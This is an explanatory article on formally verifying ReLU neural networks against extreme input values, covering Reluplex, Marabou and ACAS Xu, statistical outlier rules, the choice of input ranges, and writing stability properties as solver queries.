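# Robustness of neural networks to extreme input values in formal verification

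## Extreme inputs and what a verifier can say about them

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically how the network behaves on every input in a specified set. The set can include inputs that have never been recorded, so the method is well suited to studying extreme values, such as a sensor stuck at its maximum, a laboratory result with a misplaced decimal point, or a correct but very rare reading. Each numerical input to a network is a feature, and a feature whose value lies far outside its usual range is an outlier feature. A program called a verifier, or solver, can sometimes determine whether one such value can change the network's output by more than its users can accept. It either proves that no permitted value does so or finds one that does.

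### ReLU networks

The networks in question are feed-forward: numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and leave at the other, with no loops. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number from the layer before by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is its weighted sum z. It then passes on max(0, z), which is z itself when z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes it as a switch: off for negative sums, on for positive ones. For a whole layer, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the two steps as

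V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i),

where V_{i−1} holds the values of the previous layer, W_i the weights and B_i the biases. The last layer usually stops at the weighted sum. Training sets the weights, and a verifier takes them as given.

Katz and colleagues illustrate what ReLUs do with a small network that has a single input x and two neurons between input and output, whose weighted sums are x and −x. The output is the sum of the two neurons' results, max(0, x) + max(0, −x). When x is positive, only the first neuron is on and the output is x. When x is negative, only the second is on and the output is −x. The graph is two straight lines that meet at zero.

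Larger networks have more pieces but the same structure. With each ReLU fixed as on or off, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it reduces to a single affine formula (a linear one plus a constant). That formula holds for the inputs that produce those on-off states. The network is therefore a piecewise linear function, and with n ReLUs it has at most 2ⁿ combinations of states. If one feature changes while the others stay fixed, the output follows a line with a finite number of bends. After the last bend, it continues straight at whatever slope the weights give. If no training example lies that far out, nothing in training checked that slope.

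### From tests to queries

The obvious way to examine extreme inputs is to try some: set the feature to its maximum, its minimum and a few thousand values in between, and run the network on each. But a test checks one input and not the whole set of admissible ones, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out, and ReLU networks can misbehave in very narrow places. Three neurons are enough to build a spike:

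1000 · [max(0, z − a) − 2 max(0, z − a − 0.001) + max(0, z − a − 0.002)].

This expression is zero except between a and a + 0.002, where it rises to 1 and falls back to zero. A sweep in steps of 0.01 can miss that interval.

If only one feature varies and the rest are fixed, an engineer can still find all the bends by direct calculation. A solver is much easier to justify when the other features can vary too, because testing only 100 values for each of five features takes ten billion runs. Earlier certification methods tested the aircraft system described below in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to prove that networks with continuous inputs have no faulty behaviour. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, give the same reason for the interest in formal methods across the 46 studies they reviewed.

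A verification query replaces the list of test inputs with a description. It has three parts: the network f, a set X of permitted inputs, and a condition on the output that must never occur. The solver looks for a violation:

is there an x in X such that f(x) meets the forbidden condition?

SAT, short for satisfiable, means that some input in X violates the desired property, and the solver returns that input as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds on all of X.

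Two toy queries can be settled by hand. The first uses the two-neuron network above, permits x between 0 and 1, and forbids outputs between 0.5 and 1. The answer is SAT, and Reluplex finds the counterexample x = 0.5. The second, from *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), is whether a network with two inputs, each between 1 and 2, can output −1. The output is the result of one ReLU plus twice the result of another. Neither result can be negative, so the answer is UNSAT. This holds for all of the infinitely many input pairs, and proving it doesn't require running the network on any of them.

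A solver is sound if whatever it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Some verifiers give up completeness for speed. The definition in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) allows for this with a third outcome, inconclusive, besides proof and counterexample. Even a complete solver may need more time than is available. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method has a worst-case running time that grows only polynomially with network size. In their experiments, one property held on 41 networks, but the solver timed out on four more, which leaves open whether the property holds for those four.

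### Three ways an input can change

Most work on robustness starts from small adversarial changes, which shift many features very slightly and flip the network's answer although a person would see no difference. The corresponding property, local robustness, means that the output stays stable for all inputs within a stated distance of one given input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a typical case from the yearly contest, in which verifiers run on the same queries. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and each number may change by 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

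In an outlier, one feature or a few move far from their usual values while the rest stay put. This can happen by accident. *Reducing number entry errors* (Thimbleby and Cairns, 2010) describes a case involving an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate. The pump ran at 68 millilitres an hour instead of the 6.8 ordered, and the patient died the next day. An investigation found that the decimal-point key needed more force than the digit keys, and that a user could easily believe the point had registered when it had not. Thimbleby and Cairns class this as an "out by 10" error, meaning that the intended number and the number acted on differ by a factor of at least ten. The pump's software was ordinary code, but a neural network that took the infusion rate as a feature would receive 68 in the same form as any other number, with nothing to mark it as an error.

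Equipment can produce such values without a typing error. In a comparison of tuberculosis blood tests, *Within-Subject Interlaboratory Variability of QuantiFERON-TB Gold In-Tube Tests* traces a group of extreme results to an optical reader that reported anything above its working range as 9.999. One laboratory used that figure in its calculations and obtained concentrations of 37.4 to 102.5 units for six people, while two other laboratories found 8.6 to 18.4. *Evaluation of the feasibility of anomaly detection for dose management* (2025) examines input errors in PET scan records, and many of the erroneous values were off by several orders of magnitude.

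An input as a whole can be unlike the training data even when no single feature is unusual, which researchers call distribution shift. For example, a network trained on sunny images may be given a foggy one in which every pixel has a perfectly possible brightness. Distribution shift is harder to express as a set of permitted inputs, because someone has to specify how fog changes an image. One of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list uses a second neural network to slant images of handwritten digits. Each query is to check whether the classifier still recognises the digit across a permitted range of settings for the slanting network. Six of the competing tools answered all 72 queries in that set.

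The boundaries are not sharp, since a single outlier makes the whole input unusual. For a solver, the difference is the shape of the permitted set, and a set designed for one purpose works badly for another. To cover the pump error, a local robustness query would have to permit a distance of at least 61.2, the gap between 6.8 and 68. Under the usual definition, every other feature could then also move by 61.2, and a counterexample might combine a dozen absurd values that would never occur together. A useful query has to specify which feature may be wrong and keep the others close to their recorded values.

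### Reluplex, ACAS Xu and Marabou

Reluplex was the first solver to answer such queries completely on networks of a practically useful size. Five researchers at Stanford University published it in 2017. Its name combines ReLU with simplex, the standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, which they extended to handle ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had managed networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four general-purpose logic solvers and a commercial optimiser on eight simple queries, allowing four hours for each. Two of the logic solvers answered two queries each, the other two answered none, and the optimiser answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries had counterexamples, so the comparison tested the solvers' ability to find counterexamples, not to prove that none exist. Separate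 experiments on the same family of networks produced the proofs. CAV, the annual conference on computer-aided verification, gave the five researchers its 2024 award.

That family is ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, large enough to be a concern on certified avionics hardware, and then trained 45 small networks to replace it in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. Two other quantities, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network to use. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system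 gives the advice with the lowest score. ACAS Xu became the field's standard test case. The first verification runs took from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, three of the thirteen tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

Marabou, released in 2019, began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that a newer search procedure has replaced the original as the default, and that the tool now handles more than ten kinds of non-linear function, up from two. Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition (VNN-COMP), ahead of every other verifier that ran without a graphics processor. It entered again in 2024, on ACAS Xu and ten other benchmarks (*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition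 (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024), but not in 2026, when tools built for graphics processors led the ranking. It is still used for research and teaching. Users can set separate lower and upper limits for each feature and add any linear condition on the outputs. The interface does not require the limits to be narrow.

### Small changes and large errors

The input ranges checked in practice are mostly narrow. Albarghouthi calls robustness to small perturbations the most-studied correctness property of neural networks, and recent applications of Marabou, such as *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), check this property. According to the competition report, most existing benchmarks consider either a small disturbance around recorded data or only part of the range of possible states. ACAS Xu is in the second group. Its safety properties cover whole regions, such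 as all encounters with a distant, slow intruder, so verifying wide ranges is feasible for a network of 300 ReLUs. But those properties only concern correct advice in a described situation and don't cover what happens when one of the five readings is false.

The closest thing to an outlier test in the competition comes from the company Collins Aerospace. Its networks estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 sensor values, and its robustness queries allow between 2 and 16 of those values to change by 5 to 40 percent. Seven tools answered every query, which is encouraging. The queries resemble outliers in that they allow comparatively large changes to a few values, but these changes are far smaller than the 900 percent error on the infusion pump.

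Outliers are large by definition, which makes verification harder in two ways. A wide input range lets more ReLUs switch between on and off, and each one that can switch may add cases for the solver to examine. It is also no longer obvious to the person writing the query what the network should do. If a few pixels change by a shade, the picture still shows the same thing, so the answer should stay the same. But if a recorded infusion rate jumps from 6.8 to 68, the right output depends on whether 68 is a typing error or the true rate, and the network receives the same input in both cases.

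## Identifying outlier features and choosing their ranges

A solver searches only the permitted set of inputs, so it cannot resolve that ambiguity or identify outliers. Someone must first decide which features may take extreme values and how extreme, and the solver's answer can depend on that decision. For example, the two-neuron network from the previous section outputs x for positive inputs and −x for negative ones. If outputs above 50 are forbidden, the solver correctly returns UNSAT when x is limited to values between 5.5 and 17.5, and correctly returns SAT when x may go up to 100, since x = 60 is a counterexample.

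*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) uses a verifier to compare independently trained networks across a whole input domain. One limitation the paper lists is that the user has to know the input ranges in advance, which can take expertise in the application. Its example is Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet.

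In research on large language models, "outlier features" usually means a few internal dimensions whose activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, are many times larger than those in other dimensions. These large values occur even on ordinary text and cause problems when engineers store activations at low precision. This section uses the term for inputs to the network instead.

### Rules based on recorded data

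*What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, defines an outlier as an observation at an abnormal distance from the other values in a sample, and notes that this leaves the analyst to decide what counts as abnormal. Statistical rules make that decision explicit. They apply to each feature separately, using its recorded values.

The most familiar rule uses the z-score, the distance of a value from the mean in units of the standard deviation:

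z_i = (x_i − x̄) / s,

where x̄ is the mean of the recorded values and s their standard deviation. The three-sigma rule flags any value whose z-score is above 3 or below −3. In a normal distribution, only about 0.3 percent of values lie that far out.

Suppose a sensor has produced ten readings: 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14 and 100. The mean is 20.2 and the standard deviation is 28.1, so the reading of 100 has a z-score of about 2.84 and the rule does not flag it. The outlier raises the mean above the other nine readings and inflates the standard deviation, both of which lower its z-score.

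A more extreme error would not help. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) explains that no z-score in a sample of n values can exceed (n−1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten values. A sample reaches this limit when n−1 readings equal a and the last one equals a + nc, for some positive c. The mean is then a + c and the standard deviation is c√n, so the last reading's z-score is (nc − c)/(c√n), which equals (n−1)/√n however large c is.

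With 1,000 readings the limit rises to 31.6, but repeated errors can still mask one another. If a share p of the readings has the same faulty value, the z-score of that value cannot exceed √((1−p)/p). At p = 0.1 this limit is 3, so the three-sigma rule misses an error repeated in a tenth of the readings, whatever the size of the data set.

Rules based on ranks avoid the problem. Let Q1 be the lower quartile, the value below which about a quarter of the readings lie, and Q3 the upper quartile. The distance between them is the interquartile range, and the usual fences are

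Q1 − 1.5 (Q3 − Q1) and Q3 + 1.5 (Q3 − Q1).

By Iglewicz and Hoaglin's method, the quartiles of the ten readings are 10 and 13, which puts the fences at 5.5 and 17.5. The reading of 100 is far beyond even the outer fences, which multiply the interquartile range by 3 instead of 1.5 and fall at 1 and 22. Conventions for quartiles differ slightly. NIST's formula gives fences of about 5.1 and 18.1, so a new reading of 18 would be an outlier by Iglewicz and Hoaglin's method but not by NIST's.

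The third rule replaces both parts of the z-score. The median x̃ takes the place of the mean, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the distances |x_i − x̃|, takes the place of the standard deviation. The modified z-score is

M_i = 0.6745 (x_i − x̃) / MAD.

The constant puts the score on roughly the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data are normally distributed. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend flagging values with scores above 3.5 or below −3.5. For the ten readings, the median is 11.5 and the MAD is 1.5, so 100 gets a score of about 40.

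| Rule | Values it accepts in this sample | Score or position of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| z-score, cutoff 3 | −64.0 to 104.4 | 2.84, accepted |
| Interquartile fences | 5.5 to 17.5 | outside |
| Modified z-score, cutoff 3.5 | 3.7 to 19.3 | 39.8, flagged |

The median and the MAD remain useful even when almost half the readings are arbitrarily wrong. But if more than half the readings are identical, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined. This is realistic for a network that takes drug doses as features, since most patients will have a dose of 0 for most drugs. Similarly, when the two quartiles are equal, any different value falls outside the fences and counts as an outlier.

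False alarms are common too. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that the 1.5 fences flag at least one value in 19.8 percent of normal samples of ten and 52.3 percent of normal samples of a hundred, so they treat a flagged value as a reason to investigate, not as a reason to discard data. More features produce more false alarms. With plenty of normal data, each new value has about a 0.7 percent chance of falling outside the fences, so a healthy record of 400 sensor values will have about three flagged. The outer fences would flag roughly one value in every thousand such records. A skewed feature, such as a concentration that is usually low and occasionally very high, produces even more false alarms, and taking logarithms first often helps.

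These rules show where the usual range ends, but they don't show how extreme an error could be. The limits 5.5 and 17.5 are a poor choice for the free feature in a verification query, because an UNSAT answer would then cover only ordinary values and leave out 100. The largest recorded value is also a poor limit, since the next error may be larger.

### Sensor limits, units and missing-data codes

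The outer limits of the range must come from knowledge of how the value reaches the network. MyEducator's *Univariate Outlier Detection*, a textbook chapter, advises looking for logically impossible values before applying any statistical rule. A negative age, for example, can be recognized as an error without computing a z-score. If a temperature sensor can only transmit values from −40 to 125 degrees, the query can let the free feature run from −40 to 125, and a proof over that range covers every reading the sensor could send. If a nurse types the value into a field that accepts three digits before the decimal point and one after, the upper limit is 999.9.

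Some errors can produce only a few specific values. A body temperature of 37 degrees Celsius becomes 98.6 if someone enters it in Fahrenheit, and a misplaced decimal point turns 6.8 into 0.68 or 68. Many databases also store a missing measurement as an impossible number such as −999, and a program that doesn't recognise the code will pass it on as a reading. To cover such a code, it is better to run two queries, one over the sensor's range and one with the feature set to exactly −999, than to extend the range down to −999. With the extended range, the solver might return −500 as a counterexample, a value that neither the sensor nor the database can produce. If all the other features keep their recorded values, the second query is unnecessary because running the network once gives the answer.

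Whether −999 is an outlier for a particular network depends on its training data. If the training records contained the code, the network may have learned a sensible response to it. If those records were cleaned but the live data is not, the network will first receive −999 in use.

The limits must also be converted into the units the network receives. Engineers commonly standardise each feature before training by replacing each value with its z-score. With the mean and standard deviation of the ten readings above, −999 becomes about −36.3, and 100 becomes 2.84, which looks like a moderately high value. Anyone who plans to set the free feature's range to −3 to 3 in standardised units should first convert that range back to the original units, where it is −64 to 104 in this example.

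Instrument faults don't always produce extreme values. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an invented sample of twenty measurements in which a wrong instrument setting has corrupted four. One of the four, 17.64, is an obvious outlier, but the other three lie between 7.36 and 7.92, as do all the correct measurements. No outlier rule will find those three. A local robustness query, rather than one about extreme values, covers this kind of error.

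### Values that are only unusual together

Rules that check one feature at a time can miss implausible combinations of values. A hospital's records may include many three-year-olds and many people who weigh 80 kilograms, so these rules will accept a record of a three-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms, even though it is almost certainly a mistake.

The standard measure for such joint outliers is the Mahalanobis distance,

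D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the whole list of features, μ the list of their means, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. For two standardised features with correlation ρ it reduces to

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Two thermometers on the same engine might have readings with a correlation of 0.95. If both readings are two standard deviations above their means, their Mahalanobis distance D is about 2.0. If one is two standard deviations above and the other two below, D is about 12.6. In normal data with two features, 99 percent of points have a D below 3.04, so the first pair is unremarkable and the second is an outlier. Checking each thermometer separately would not distinguish the two cases, because every reading has a z-score of 2 or −2.

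This measure has the same flaw as the z-score, because outliers distort the mean and covariance used to detect them. *Detecting multivariate outliers* criticises psychologists for relying on the basic version and recommends a robust one based on the minimum covariance determinant. That method looks for the most tightly packed subset containing at least half the data and computes the mean and covariance from it. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) shows that, in a two-feature data set on wine, the robust distances clearly expose eight outliers that are masked in the ordinary distances.

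The simplest way to specify permitted inputs is a box, in which every feature has its own lower and upper limit. A box cannot describe joint outliers, because it contains every combination of the values it allows. If it includes the ordinary readings (2, 2) and (−2, −2) from two thermometers, it also includes the abnormal pair (2, −2). A box that includes both (2, −2) and (−2, 2) must also include (0, 0), which is the most ordinary pair.

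Users of linear constraint solvers can target outliers better by adding a condition that relates features to each other. For instance, requiring x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 selects pairs in which the first thermometer reads much higher than the second. The standard deviation of that difference is only 0.32, so every such pair is unusual. A second query, with x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1, covers the opposite case. Writing such conditions by hand becomes impractical with dozens of correlated features. A linear solver cannot handle the Mahalanobis distance itself because its formula contains squares.

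Another approach is to train a second model to recognise ordinary inputs. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress inputs into a few numbers and reconstruct them. After training on the same data as the network under test, the autoencoder can estimate how probable a new input is, and the method rejects improbable test inputs as invalid. This can detect unusual combinations of values that nobody thought to write a rule for. The method still needs a probability threshold, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the second model.

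Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, put such a model inside the query. They use a flow model, a network that turns simple random numbers into realistic inputs and can also turn any input back into the numbers that would produce it. From those numbers it calculates a probability density, which is high for typical inputs and low for strange ones. They chose components that keep the logarithm of the density piecewise linear, so a solver such as Marabou can treat "the density is above a threshold t" as another condition on the input.

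They tested the idea on a classifier of handwritten digits, asking the verifier for an image that the classifier labels 0 or 9 with low confidence. The verifier returned noise without the density condition. Adding the condition produced counterexamples within the distribution of real digits, which revealed more about the classifier's weaknesses in practice.

A query about joint outliers would instead require a density below t. The same formula allows this in principle, but the experiment also shows why it is difficult. Nearly all possible images are noise and have a low density, so a solver given only this condition will probably return noise. The query needs a further restriction, such as fixing all but two or three features at their recorded values.

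### Searching from the network's side

Outlier rules use only the data, but one can also examine the network to find features that affect its output. Grese and Pasareanu describe how to do this with Marabou in *Verification of the learned model*. Their guidance draws on SAFESCAD, a project on cars that share control with a human driver. One of their examples is a network that predicts whether the driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast.

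A feature's sensitivity can be measured by the smallest change δ to that feature that alters the prediction while the other features stay fixed. A small δ means the network is sensitive to the feature. A solver answers only yes-or-no questions, but binary search can use those answers to estimate δ. The first query checks whether any change up to half the largest possible one alters the prediction. If the result is SAT, δ lies in the lower half of the interval, and if it is UNSAT, δ lies in the upper half. Each further query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries narrow an interval of 100 units to about 0.1. Amir and colleagues use the same search to find the largest disagreement between two networks.

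Grese and Pasareanu also recommend searching upward and downward separately, because the two results can differ greatly and may reveal a bias in the network. This matters for outliers because many faults push readings in one direction. A detached sensor often reads zero, and a saturated one reads its maximum. Suppose the driver's pulse is 70, and the prediction changes once the pulse reaches 130 but stays the same all the way down to 0. In this situation, a detached pulse sensor reading zero would not change the prediction, but a sensor that counts each beat twice could.

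Changes to individual features that are harmless alone can alter the prediction when combined. Verified explanations address this by dividing the features into a set that can vary freely within stated limits without changing the prediction and a remaining set that forms the explanation.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) sorts features one at a time into a cleared set and an explanation. At each step, Marabou checks whether the new feature and all those already cleared can change by up to ε, in any combination, without altering the prediction. If so, the new feature joins the cleared set. If not, it joins the explanation and stays fixed, and the counterexample shows how the prediction can change. In the paper's nine-feature illustration, features 4, 5 and 8 fail the check and the rest pass. This proves that the other six can all change at once by up to ε without altering the prediction,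 as long as 4, 5 and 8 keep their values.

Feature 4 failed in combination with features 1 to 3, which does not show that it is dangerous by itself. It might have passed if the procedure had started with it. Because the order matters, Wu and colleagues begin with the features that seem to influence the output least. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, this left an average of 181 pixels in the explanation, compared with 294 for a random order. The permitted change was 5 percent of the brightness range, and each image took about three minutes. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022), which also uses Marabou, focuses on speed. Within a one-hour limit, its method determined the role of 40.4 percent more features than an earlier approach and gave explanations that were 9.7 percent smaller.

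Earlier procedures included a feature in the explanation whenever the solver timed out on it, so features that matter were mixed with features that had not been ruled out. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* separates the two. Its worked example is a breast cancer classifier with nine features, whose values in the chosen record range from 0.2 to 1.0. Each may change by as much as 0.6, which is close to the scale of an outlier. Features 1 to 5 pass, feature 6 has a counterexample, and the solver times out on feature 7. The old procedure adds feature 7 to the explanation and holds it fixed. Feature 8 then passes, and the solver times out on feature 9. The new procedure marks feature 7 as unknown and lets it vary, and the solver then finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. The method found counterexamples even on networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. An unknown feature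 therefore has to remain a candidate when choosing outlier features.

### Sensitivity and outlyingness

A feature can rank high in a search for sensitivity and low in a search for outliers, or the reverse. In the driver example, the input that records whether automated steering is on can only be 0 or 1. Switching it may well change the prediction, so the network is very sensitive to it, but neither value is an outlier. The pulse has to rise by 60 beats a minute to change the prediction, so a ranking by sensitivity would put it near the bottom. Yet a faulty sensor can easily be wrong by 60 beats. A check limited to sensitive features would miss the pulse, while a check based only on outlier rules might spend hours on a feature that has almost no effect on the prediction.

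δ is most useful when compared with the largest plausible error in the same direction and the same units. If the pulse reading can be wrong by at most 40 beats a minute and δ is 60, the error cannot change the prediction for this driver at this moment, provided that the other readings are correct. If the reading can be wrong by 70, the outlier query has a counterexample. Comparing the δ of one feature with the δ of another is less informative, since 60 beats a minute and 60 metres have no common scale.

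A feature that doesn't affect the classification under small changes may still affect it under large ones. Wu and colleagues varied ε, the largest change allowed in each pixel, for an image of a handwritten 0. At 1 percent of the brightness range, every pixel could vary without affecting the classification, so the explanation contained no pixels that had to stay fixed. At 5 percent, some pixels had to stay fixed, and more had to at 100 percent, where a pixel may go from black to white as in a broken camera. A verified explanation can therefore rule out outlier features only if it is computed with the full range that a fault could produce. The proof then covers simultaneous faults in all the features ruled out.

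All these results apply to a single recorded input. A pulse that doesn't change the network's output for a rested driver may change it for a tired one, because the output also depends on the other features. Grese and Pasareanu suggest grouping similar records that share a label and verifying the network around the centre of each group, which gives larger regions than checks around individual records. For outlier features, this means repeating the search at each centre, since the candidates can differ between groups.

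## Writing stability under an outlier as a formal property

The free feature and its range determine which inputs the solver may try. The query also needs a forbidden output condition, which requires an exact definition of stability. The literature on Reluplex and Marabou has no standard property called "outlier robustness", and the closest existing term, "stability", has several meanings. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* uses it as another name for local robustness. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a limit on how much changing one feature can change the output, from any starting input.

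### Four candidate properties

Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let x* be a recorded input that serves as the reference. The tolerance c is the largest change in the output that still counts as stable. For now, the output is a single number. Local robustness lets every feature move by the same small distance ε:

if |x_i − x*_i| ≤ ε for every feature i, then |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ c.

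For an outlier, only feature j needs a wide range, from l to u. If the other features keep their recorded values, the property is single-feature stability:

if l ≤ x_j ≤ u and x_i = x*_i for every i ≠ j, then |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ c.

A proof of this for a patient who weighs 72 kilograms doesn't cover the same patient at 72.1. It is therefore usually worth letting each of the other features vary by its ordinary measurement error ε_i:

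if l ≤ x_j ≤ u and |x_i − x*_i| ≤ ε_i for every i ≠ j, then |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ c.

The permitted set is now a box that is long in one direction and thin in all the others. Global stability has no reference input. It compares any two inputs x and x′ from the domain D, which contains everything the network may receive:

if x_i = x′_i for every i ≠ j, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ c.

| Property | Feature j | Other features | Starting points covered |
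|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | within ε of its recorded value | within ε of their recorded values | one |
| Single-feature stability | anywhere from l to u | fixed | one |
| The same with noise | anywhere from l to u | within ε_i of their recorded values | one |
| Global stability | anywhere in the domain | anywhere in the domain, but the same in both inputs | all |

Single-feature stability with noise implies single-feature stability without it. Global stability implies single-feature stability without noise at every recorded input, as long as the range from l to u lies within the domain. Global stability doesn't imply the version with noise, because it covers only pairs x and x′ that agree exactly on all the other features.

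The first three properties describe the effect of adding an error to a correct record x*. In use, the network receives a record that already contains the error, and x* is unknown. Single-feature stability is still useful if someone suspects feature j. The correct and received records differ only in that feature, so the received record can serve as the reference. If the solver then proves stability over the feature's full range, the correct value would have given an output within c of the one the network produced. Global stability guarantees this in advance for every record.

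### Keeping a label and keeping a number

A classifier's output is a list of scores, one for each class, and the class with the best score is its label. Stability can then mean that the label stays the same:

class(f(x)) = class(f(x*)).

This condition needs no tolerance. A condition for regression, where the output is a quantity such as the remaining life of a component, needs one because almost any change in the input changes the output slightly.

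Checking only the label can miss a large change in confidence. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, show a picture that a network classified as a ship with 96 percent confidence. After a small change to the pixels, the label was still "ship", but the confidence was 22 percent. Checking only the label can also exaggerate a problem. In another of their examples, the label changed from "horse" to "deer", but the network was only 24 percent confident in "deer", against 20 percent for "horse".

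Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, used Marabou to check both kinds of condition on small image classifiers. One network, trained to limit changes in its output, stayed within the tolerance for all the clothing images they checked but kept the correct label for only 34 percent of them. Part of that gap may come from images the network misclassified from the start, since these count as failures under the label condition. Even so, proving that the scores stay within some tolerance does not prove that the label stays the same.

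Casadio and colleagues also tested Lipschitz robustness, which makes the tolerance proportional to the change in the input:

|f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ L · |x − x*|.

This condition is very strict close to x*, where the permitted change shrinks to zero, and none of their networks satisfied it for any image. For outliers it is too lenient, because the permitted change grows with the error. An infusion rate that is wrong by 61.2 would be allowed to move the output by 61.2L. A fixed c avoids this problem because it permits the same change however large the error is.

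All these conditions compare the network's outputs only with each other, so a network can satisfy them even if its output for x* is wrong. For example, a network that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) therefore call a classifier robust on an input only if it is stable there and its prediction is correct.

### Turning the property into a query

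The solver searches for a counterexample, so a query keeps the property's input condition and negates its output condition. For regression, the negation of |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ c is f(x) > f(x*) + c or f(x) < f(x*) − c. Each is a linear condition that a solver can handle, so the user can run one query for each. Stability holds if both queries return UNSAT and fails if either returns SAT.

Classification requires one query for each rival class. If an ACAS Xu network advises a weak left turn for the reference input, "weak left" has the lowest of the five scores. A violation means that one of the other four scores is at least as low, so there are four queries. Marabou's linear constraints use ≤, ≥ and =, so users write "at least as low" instead of "lower". This counts a tie as a violation, which makes the check conservative.

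A network with two features and two ReLUs is small enough to follow by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

y = h₁ − 0.9 · h₂

The reference input is (1, 0). It gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so y = 1. Let x₁ be the free feature, keep x₂ at 0 and set the tolerance to 1.4. Outputs from −0.4 to 2.4 then count as stable. The first query lets x₁ run from −1 to 5:

is there an x₁ with −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 5 and x₂ = 0 such that y < −0.4 or y > 2.4?

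The second has a wider range:

is there an x₁ with −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ = 0 such that y < −0.4 or y > 2.4?

The second query permits every input that the first does, so a counterexample to the first would also refute the second, and a proof of the second would also prove the first. Replacing x₂ = 0 with a condition such as −0.1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.1 would add noise. Local robustness with ε = 0.1 would also restrict x₁ to between 0.9 and 1.1, which excludes outliers.

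### Why global stability needs two copies of the network

In both queries, the solver compares y with −0.4 and 2.4. These numbers are known before the search starts, because running the network once on the reference input gives f(x*). Global stability has no fixed numbers to compare against, since both outputs depend on inputs that the solver has yet to choose. Comparing the highest and lowest outputs over the whole domain doesn't work either, because they may occur at different values of the other features, and then their difference isn't due to feature j alone.

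The solution is to give the solver two copies of the network in a single query. Katz and colleagues described this in 2017 for what they call global adversarial robustness. The copies have the same weights but separate inputs, which may differ by at most δ in any feature, and the property requires every pair of corresponding outputs to agree within a tolerance. For an outlier in feature j, the distance limit gives way to the equations x_i = x′_i for all the other features. In the small example, the second copy is

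h₁′ = ReLU(x₁′ + x₂)

h₂′ = ReLU(x₁′ + x₂ − 2)

y′ = h₁′ − 0.9 · h₂′

Both copies use the same variable x₂, because that feature doesn't change. The forbidden condition is y − y′ > 1.4. One inequality is enough, because swapping x and x′ turns any violation in the other direction into a violation of this one.

The inputs (−1, 0) and (2, 0) give outputs of 0 and 2, so they are a counterexample to global stability with a tolerance of 1.4. Yet each output is only 1 away from the reference output. If every output on a line is within c of the reference, two of them can still differ by up to 2c. Moving from single-feature to global stability may therefore require a larger tolerance for the same network.

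The second copy of the network adds a lot of computation. An ACAS Xu network would go from 300 ReLUs to 600, which squares the maximum number of on-off combinations. The inputs are also no longer confined to a small region, so more of those ReLUs can switch. Katz and colleagues could prove their global property only on small networks.

The two-copy problem, though, is in the same worst-case complexity class as an ordinary verification query. If the tolerance is zero, global stability means that feature j has no effect on the output, which computer security researchers call non-interference when the feature is private. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that checking non-interference is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so finding a violation is NP-complete.

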